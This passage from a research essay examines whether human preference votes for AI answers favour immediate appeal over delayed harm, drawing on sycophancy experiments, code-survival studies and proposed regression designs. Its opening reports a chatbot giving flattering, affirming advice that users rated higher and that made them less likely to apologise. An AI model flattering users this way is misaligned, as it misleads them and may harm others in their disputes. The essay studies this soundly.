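People thus gave better ratings to the advice that made them less willing to apologise or change. The advice also affected the messages they wrote to the other person in the dispute, not only their answers on a scale. Among those who had read disapproving advice, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming advice.

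Many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest, about as often as others described the disapproving one that way. This suggests that they hadn't recognised the flattery, rather than that they had noticed and liked it. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may change once they can see the sycophancy, but leave that question for future research.

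These results are limited evidence about durable quality. Participants reported their intentions in the same session as their ratings, and nobody checked later whether they had apologised or whether apologising had helped. The study also has no information from the other person in the quarrel, who may have had the most to lose from the affirming advice. A participant could accurately rate that advice as good for themselves even if following it harmed somebody else.

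In the third experiment, it isn't clear which advice was better. The researchers asked participants to choose an ambiguous conflict from their own past. Some participants had probably behaved well, and a chatbot that called their actions morally unacceptable deserved a low rating. There was no neutral version, so the difference in ratings could come from a dislike of unfair criticism as much as from a taste for flattery. The imagined disputes are better in this respect, because forum users had at least agreed that the person was in the wrong.

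Screening also narrowed the sample in the third experiment, from 1,713 recruits to 800. Of those excluded, 881 were ineligible, largely because they could not recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, and another 32 failed an attention check. Each remaining participant talked to only one version of the chatbot, so none of them chose between affirming and disapproving advice as arena voters would.

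### Code that people accept and then delete

Programming tools can record a delayed judgment without asking for one. An assistant suggests code, the programmer accepts or rejects it, much like casting a vote, and the tool later checks whether the accepted code is still there. Deletion or heavy editing suggests that the programmer changed their mind.

*Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) compares acceptance with survival in this way. Ansible Lightspeed suggests pieces of code, about six lines long, for automating computer systems. The study covers 62,099 suggestions made between April 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 40,938 of them, or 66 per cent.

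| What happened to the accepted suggestion | Number | Share of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| The user kept it unchanged | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| The user edited less than half of it | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| The user made a small edit that changed its main command | 306 | 0.7% |
| The user edited at least half of it | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| The user deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Sahoo and colleagues count only the first two rows as "strong acceptance", which lowers the acceptance rate from 66 to 49 per cent of all suggestions. By this stricter measure, about one acceptance in four didn't last.

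Some of that one in four may not have been mistakes caused by surface appeal. The tool displayed its suggestions in grey text, which may have been hard to read, so some users may have accepted a suggestion just to read it properly. Others may have been trying out different requests and deleting the results. Sahoo and colleagues offer both explanations but can't tell which is right. A user who rewrote most of a suggestion may still have found it a helpful start.

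Survival is also a poor guide to correctness. Script A from the online shop would have survived for three months, and the owner might have deleted a correct script after one day because the shop had changed its numbering system. To interpret a deletion, researchers would need to know why it happened.

In an earlier study of GitHub Copilot, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues examined whether the survival of accepted code was related to how useful programmers found the tool. They checked whether the code was unchanged, or mostly unchanged, after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. They then compared these records with 2,047 survey responses about how productive users felt with Copilot.

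The share of suggestions that users accepted correlated at 0.24 with how productive they felt. Every measure of survival had a weaker correlation, including the number of suggestions per hour that remained unchanged. Survival over short periods generally predicted how productive users felt better than survival over longer periods did. Users' overall opinion of the tool was therefore more closely related to their first reactions than to whether the code survived.

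This suggests immediate-appeal bias only weakly, because the correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in how productive people felt. Programmers also change code for reasons unrelated to its quality, and Ziegler and colleagues expect that after a while they stop thinking of the code as Copilot's. Ten minutes is also far too short for a fault like script A's to appear.

Both studies followed the people most likely to have found the tool useful. Sahoo and colleagues analysed the suggestions of 3,910 people who had used Lightspeed on more than one day, and left out the other 6,786 who had agreed to share their data. Ziegler and colleagues emailed 17,420 Copilot users, most of whom did not reply. Anyone who gave up on either tool after it produced bad code is probably missing from the data.

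Survival records also leave out rejected suggestions, because that code never entered the file. They can therefore reveal some of the suggestions that users were wrong to accept, but none that they were wrong to reject. Lightspeed's returning users rejected about 21,000 suggestions, and some of these may have worked better than what the users wrote instead.

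## The labelled data that would separate the explanations

Second ratings and deleted code show that people sometimes reverse a choice, but not why they first made it. They may have missed a fault in the answer, not cared whom it would harm, or given the harm less weight because it was months away. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know much more about the losses that answers cause, and they would need votes that nobody has collected yet.

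### Five fields to add

Researchers would have to add five fields to each preference comparison.

| Field | What it helps to isolate | Records that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the loss each answer causes | The value of polish when neither answer causes a loss | Tests run later, repair times, expert estimates |
| Date the loss arrives | Discounting | Dates of failed tests, reverted code and resolved forecasts |
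| Who bears the loss | Indifference | The rater's role (user or hired worker), otherwise a new question |
| Whether a rater could have detected it | Faults that nobody could have seen | Expert review under the rater's conditions |
| Whether this rater did detect it | Undetected error | Written reasons, where they exist, otherwise a question after the vote |

The size of the loss needs a unit that works for both answers, such as hours of repair work. The date should be when the damage happens, which may be well before anyone notices it. A test can sometimes predict the date. In the online shop example, a researcher could run both scripts on 70,000 invented orders in a few minutes, then count how many script A handled before it began to overwrite old ones. Dividing that count by the shop's daily orders would give the number of days until the damage starts.

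Researchers could test whether a rater could have detected the fault by giving experienced programmers the same screen and the same amount of time. If four out of ten find it, a typical rater had a chance of noticing it, though perhaps not a good one. To learn whether the person who voted did notice it, researchers would have to ask that person whether either answer would cause trouble, and when.

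Researchers should wait until annotators have voted before asking whether they noticed any errors, because people who looked for errors first in Hosking and colleagues' experiment seemed to give them more weight. Researchers should also ask about pairs with no errors, since an annotator who reports errors in every answer hasn't shown that they can detect them.

### Where the labels could come from

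Software is the most promising source, because programmers usually keep a dated history of every change. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) describes an analysis of 567 changes proposed by the coding agent Claude Code. Projects accepted 83.8 per cent of them, but acceptance alone doesn't show whether quality would hold up over months.

Some companies already measure whether users keep AI-written code as well as whether they accept it. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, tracks a "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code that remains in a user's project after fixed intervals. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that one update to Copilot led to a 12 per cent higher acceptance rate and 20 per cent more characters that users accepted and kept.

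Researchers who use such records must make many measurement decisions, which can determine the result. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, followed 854,139 lines of code in 215 open-source projects and varied nine of these decisions, such as whether renaming a variable counts as a change. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed code by Devin, an autonomous agent, sooner than human code. Only 3 showed this when they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. The results for agents that work under human supervision were steadier and mostly suggested that their code lasted longer than human code.

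The length of the follow-up matters just as much when losses are delayed. Rahman and colleagues list earlier studies that followed code for three weeks, 30 days and 90 days. Even the 90-day study would have ended just before script A began to overwrite orders.

A change to AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean the code was faulty. In one study that Rahman and colleagues describe, people modified AI-written files most often to extend features. A useful label therefore has to include the reason for a change. Language models identified these reasons about as well as people did, with agreement scores of 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Keyword rules scored 0.38.

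Researchers also have to stop a few huge changes from dominating the results. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives every accepted change the same weight, however many lines it contains, and compares the agent's lines with human lines in the same project.

Forecasts have a different advantage. If two answers disagree about whether a bill will become law by June, everyone learns in June which one was right, including people who preferred the other. But the outcome doesn't show how much the wrong answer harmed anyone who relied on it.

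Experts could fill some of these gaps by estimating losses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that researchers can add labels to old votes on a large scale. Their automated grader matched the agreed judgments of five experts on 92.9 per cent of 99 unseen examples. But their labels for how much was at stake measure loss only crudely and include no dates.

### Six sets of comparisons

With these fields, researchers could build sets of pairs for which the explanations predict different votes. They would start with a polished script and a plain one that do the same job equally well, then add a fault to the polished script. In a matching set, they would add the fault to the plain script instead, so that raters couldn't learn to treat polish as a warning sign.

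The table continues the earlier example, in which polish adds 1 and the loss subtracts 4. Each column describes raters with a single weakness. The first group thinks a hidden, delayed fault has only a 25 per cent chance of causing the loss. The second gives other people's losses a quarter of their full weight, and the third does the same for a loss three months away. The figures show how many raters in each group would choose the polished script. Unless marked otherwise, someone other than the rater bears the loss.

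| Set of pairs | Undetected error | Indifference | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts differ only in surface appeal | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Polished script has an immediate, visible error | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Equal loss after three months, not disclosed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same delayed loss, disclosed | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Same delayed loss, disclosed, and the rater pays | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Undisclosed pairs, second vote after the outcome | 5% | 50% | 5% |

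When the loss is delayed and undisclosed, as in most existing votes, all three groups choose alike. Disclosure changes only the votes of people who had missed the fault. The fall in their votes for the faulty answer, from 50 to 5 per cent, directly measures immediate-appeal bias because it compares their choices with and without knowledge of the loss.

Making raters bear the consequences of their choices changes only the votes of indifferent raters. A researcher can't destroy a rater's business records, but could require twenty minutes of dull correction work, either today or at a session in three months.

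People who missed the fault and people who discounted it both change their votes after the outcome. Researchers could tell them apart by also collecting second votes on the disclosed pairs. People who cared about the loss but had missed the fault would already have rejected the polished script when they read the disclosure, so only the discounters would change their votes three months later.

Second votes also have a weakness, because people judge the same decision more harshly if it turned out badly. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, replicated this effect in a survey of 2,058 Americans. The second votes should therefore cover some faulty scripts that did no harm, perhaps because the shop closed in the second month.

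Liang and colleagues' method of simulating the outcome would avoid the wait, but a simulated three months gives nobody a real delay to discount.

Real raters will rarely match a single column. If the disclosed pairs came out at 30 per cent, some raters might be discounting steeply and others hardly at all, or everyone might be discounting a little. Researchers need a regression to quantify such results.

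### One coefficient for each delay

The regression is the same logistic model as before, with a separate coefficient for losses at each delay:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aS − b₀L₀ − b₁L₁ − b₃L₃ − b₁₃L₁₃))

Here *S* is how much more surface appeal A has than B. *L₀* is how many more hours of loss A causes immediately, and *L₁*, *L₃* and *L₁₃* are the same difference after one, three and thirteen months. If script A causes ten hours of repair work three months later and B causes none, *L₃* is 10 and the other losses are 0. Each *b* measures how strongly an hour of loss at that delay counts against an answer.

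In the earlier notation, each of these coefficients is a product:

b_t = c × w × q × D(t) × v

The new symbol *v* is how bad an hour of loss is for whoever suffers it. If researchers disclose both the immediate and the delayed losses, *q* is 1 for both. If *c*, *w* and *v* are also the same at both delays, they cancel:

b₃ / b₀ = D(3 months) / D(0) = D(3 months)

since a loss today has a weight of 1. The remaining sets supply the other two quantities in the same way, as these invented coefficients show.

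| Loss | Coefficient per hour | Ratio to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, disclosed, rater pays | 0.40 | |
| Three months away, disclosed, rater pays | 0.32 | D = 0.80 |
| Three months away, disclosed, someone else pays | 0.16 | w = 0.50 |
| Three months away, not disclosed, someone else pays | 0.04 | q = 0.25 |

In this example, the weak response to delayed losses comes mostly from missed faults, partly from indifference, and least from discounting. Most votes in current datasets are like those in the last line.

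Economists have used this kind of regression on other subjects. In *Estimating discount rates for environmental quality from utility-based choice experiments*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2008) asked 2,914 Americans to choose between policies for cleaning up lakes and rivers. The costs always began immediately, but the improvement began either immediately or after two, four or six years. A one-point improvement in water quality had a coefficient of 0.148 if it began immediately and 0.114 if it began after two years, a ratio of 0.77, which corresponds to a discount rate of 14.3 per cent a year. Over four and six years the rates were 8.4 and 8.7 per cent, so people discounted the first two years most steeply.

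The immediate loss also makes it possible, in principle, to estimate present bias, which can't be estimated from two later dates alone. In the quasi-hyperbolic model, with time in months, b₁/b₀ equals βδ and b₁₃/b₁ equals δ¹². But Enke and colleagues' results mean that part of any estimated β could reflect calculation mistakes. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) found that, in models of repeated choices, data could be used to estimate the product βδ precisely, but β and δ separately much less precisely.

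One recommended test for present bias is to look for people who change their minds as a date approaches, or who accept limits on their own future choices. For example, a rater might ask a site to hide all formatting from next month's answers. But someone who expects to overlook mistakes in well-formatted answers might make the same request, so it wouldn't prove present bias.

### What the ratio assumes

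The ratio b₃/b₀ equals the discount factor only if time is the sole relevant difference between the two losses. Raters may find a warning about a distant loss less believable than one about an immediate loss. De Groote and Verboven (2018) faced this problem when studying solar panels in Flanders in *Subsidies and Time Discounting in New Technology Adoption*. Households paid for the panels immediately and received subsidies for up to 20 years. Because the government changed these future subsidies several times, they could compare the effect of later payments with that of immediate costs.

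Households behaved as if they discounted the later benefits at 15 per cent a year, when the market interest rate was about 3 per cent. De Groote and Verboven accept that this could reflect short-sightedness or doubt that the government would keep paying. A researcher who tells raters they will face a loss in three months should therefore ask them how likely they think that loss is.

Raters also have to take in the information. Allcott and Wozny (2014) found in *Gasoline Prices, Fuel Economy, and the Energy Paradox* that the American car market took up to six months to respond to changes in petrol prices, even though those prices are public. Economists who run choice experiments call ignoring a listed feature "attribute non-attendance", which Lew (2018) discusses together with discounting in *Discounting future payments in stated preference choice experiments*. A simple check is to ask raters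 afterwards what the loss was and when it was due.

The weight *w* must also stay the same at both delays. Even if it does, personal involvement may affect discounting itself. Viscusi and colleagues found lower discount rates among people who had visited a lake or river in the past year than among those who hadn't. If the same is true of AI answers, a discount factor estimated from hired raters may be too low for the people who use the answers.

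The regression also depends on two assumptions, that losing ten hours is ten times as bad as losing one and that losing an hour is equally bad at every date. Researchers can test the first by varying the size of the loss at each delay. The second is harder to test, since a shop owner may expect to be less busy in three months.

Another assumption is that raters find it equally easy to weigh immediate and delayed losses. Researchers could test this by borrowing Enke and colleagues' idea and describing an immediate loss as ten hours reduced by 10 per cent three times, which is 7.29 hours. If raters treat this as five hours, some of their apparent discounting of real delays probably comes from poor arithmetic.

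Finally, raters differ. If half of them barely respond to any loss and the other half respond strongly, the strong responders will largely determine the ratio. Viscusi and colleagues also fitted a model that allowed people's coefficients to differ and got similar results, but the results might not be similar for raters of AI answers.

### Asking raters about money

A separate questionnaire could test whether the ratio reflects discounting. The usual tool is a multiple price list, in which people make a series of choices between a fixed sum now and a rising sum later. Someone who prefers $100 today to $105 in three months, but would wait for $110, has a three-month discount factor between 0.91 and 0.95. To test for present bias, researchers repeat the list with both dates pushed back by the same amount.

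Toubia and colleagues used three such lists to measure discounting and another three to measure present bias, and their data are public. Researchers could ask people who rate AI answers the same questions and compare the results with the votes on disclosed losses.

If b₃/b₀ measures discounting, people who are impatient about money should have a lower ratio than patient people. They should respond more weakly to the delayed loss but just as strongly to the immediate one. If they respond more weakly to both, they probably vote more carelessly or care less about the loss. Researchers could also fit the votes and the money choices together, first with one shared discount factor and then with a separate factor for each, to see whether separate factors fit much better.

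This test should use the disclosed set. If raters aren't told about the fault, impatient ones might choose the faulty script more often because they spend less time checking. The votes would then correlate with the questionnaire even though those raters hadn't discounted the loss.

A weak correlation would be harder to interpret than a strong one, because people may discount repair work differently from money and the questionnaire measures discounting with some error. Toubia and colleagues repeated many of their other tasks within a few weeks and found average agreement of 82 per cent between the two sets of answers, but they didn't repeat the discounting questions. A new study should ask those questions twice.

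### How many votes

Suppose that 60 per cent of raters choose the faulty script when nobody has told them about the fault, and 50 per cent choose it when somebody has. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a difference (the power) and at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting one that doesn't exist (the level). The number of votes needed in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

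The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The two products in the middle measure how much individual votes vary, and the denominator is the square of the difference between the two proportions. If the difference were 5 points instead of 10 (55 versus 50 per cent), each group would need about 1,560 votes.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a simpler rule for testing one group against an even split. The number of votes needed for 90 per cent power is about 2.63 divided by the square of the share's distance from 0.5, which is 263 votes for a share of 0.6. The comparison above needs more votes per group, despite its lower power, because both percentages are uncertain.

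Close results are common. Lee found that 41 per cent of the model comparisons in BigCodeArena, where visitors run the code before voting, were within 10 points of an even split.

If researchers use an archive instead of collecting new votes, most pairs won't be suitable. If 5 per cent qualify, they will have to screen about 7,700 pairs for one group or 15,400 for two. That is feasible, because Compar:IA's 137,293 decisive votes would yield nearly 6,900 suitable pairs at the same rate, enough for 17 groups. But the 5 per cent is an assumption, and delayed faults with a clear date may be much rarer. At half a per cent, researchers would have to screen 77,000 pairs for each group.

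The formula also assumes that votes are independent. If each rater casts ten votes, and votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of votes nearly doubles, to about 730. Rahman and colleagues' results for Devin show how easily a finding can disappear when researchers account for this kind of dependence.

Estimating a discount factor requires even more data. Suppose the coefficients are 0.40 for an immediate loss and 0.32 for a delayed one, each with a standard error of 0.04. The ratio is 0.80, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.05, which includes both steep discounting and none. Viscusi and colleagues had 14,570 choices, and their interval for the yearly discount factor over a two-year delay was 0.86 to 0.90. A few hundred votes could therefore show that disclosure matters, but they probably couldn't show how patient raters are.

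### Missing outcomes and biased labels

Researchers can't observe the outcome of an answer that nobody used. This is a minor problem for code and forecasts, because they can test both scripts or check both predictions. But when someone asks whether to resign from a job and follows one answer, researchers can't see what would have happened if that person had followed the other.

Another option is to give the two answers to different users at random and compare the average results. Cursor already runs such experiments, testing versions of its software side by side on real usage. They show which kind of answer works better on average, but not whether any single vote was right or wrong.

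Follow-up is also selective, as it was in the studies of Lightspeed and Copilot. Suppose 100 people use script A, 40 report back, and 10 of those report a failure. The failure rate among those who replied is 25 per cent, but the rate among all 100 could be anywhere from 10 to 70 per cent. Researchers can narrow this range by choosing a small random sample of the silent users and trying hard to reach them.

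Payment also helps keep participants. Toubia and colleagues offered a $10 bonus for completing four surveys in about a month, and 82 per cent of those who completed the first also completed the last. At that rate, a group of 385 second votes would require starting with about 470 people, and more if the wait is three months.

Labels from language models are cheap, but the models may make the same mistakes as the raters, as GPT-4 may have done in Sharma and colleagues' regression. High agreement between a model and human experts doesn't rule this out, because the experts may have been fooled too.

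A better check is to compare a random sample of the model's labels with what actually happened, separately for chosen and rejected answers and for long and short ones. Researchers should also hide the vote from the model and remove the formatting before it judges an answer. Checking matters because automatic labels can mislead. In Rahman and colleagues' study, keyword rules suggested that people changed Devin's code and human-written code for different reasons, but labels assigned by hand did not confirm this.

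### What a warning does to the vote

Telling raters about later consequences makes the task different from an ordinary arena vote. A rater who reads "this script will lose data in three months" may reject the script because the warning is alarming, regardless of how much data will be lost or when. Researchers can reduce this effect by putting warnings on both scripts, for example ten hours of repair work for one and two hours for the other. They can also vary the hours and add a separate regression term for the presence of a warning. The warnings should come from the researchers, because raters might reward a script for honesty if it included its own warning.

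Even then, the results would describe people who know about the loss, and most arena voters don't. This would limit the results' use for predicting ordinary votes, but not for measuring discounting, which applies only to known losses.

### What archives can provide

Researchers could start with the votes they already have. They could run tests on archived code, find pairs in which one answer fails immediately and pairs in which one fails later, and compare how often voters chose the faulty answer. According to the table of predictions, indifferent voters would accept both kinds of fault equally often, while the other two groups would reject immediate faults far more often. A large difference would count against indifference as the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show whether voters missed the later faults or discounted them.

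Experts could extend the archive analysis a little by labelling delayed faults that are obvious from the answer, such as a script that relies on a service whose closing date the answer mentions. If voters rejected answers with these faults as firmly as answers with obvious immediate errors, steep discounting would be unlikely. If they rejected them less firmly, they might have been discounting, or they might not have read the line with the date.

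Measuring the value of polish requires rewriting answers and collecting new votes on them, so archives are less useful for it. Tests that disclose losses, change who pays, ask raters what they noticed, collect second votes or use money questionnaires also need new participants. The disclosed pairs are probably the best place to begin, because they separate missed faults from the other explanations without a three-month wait for the result.
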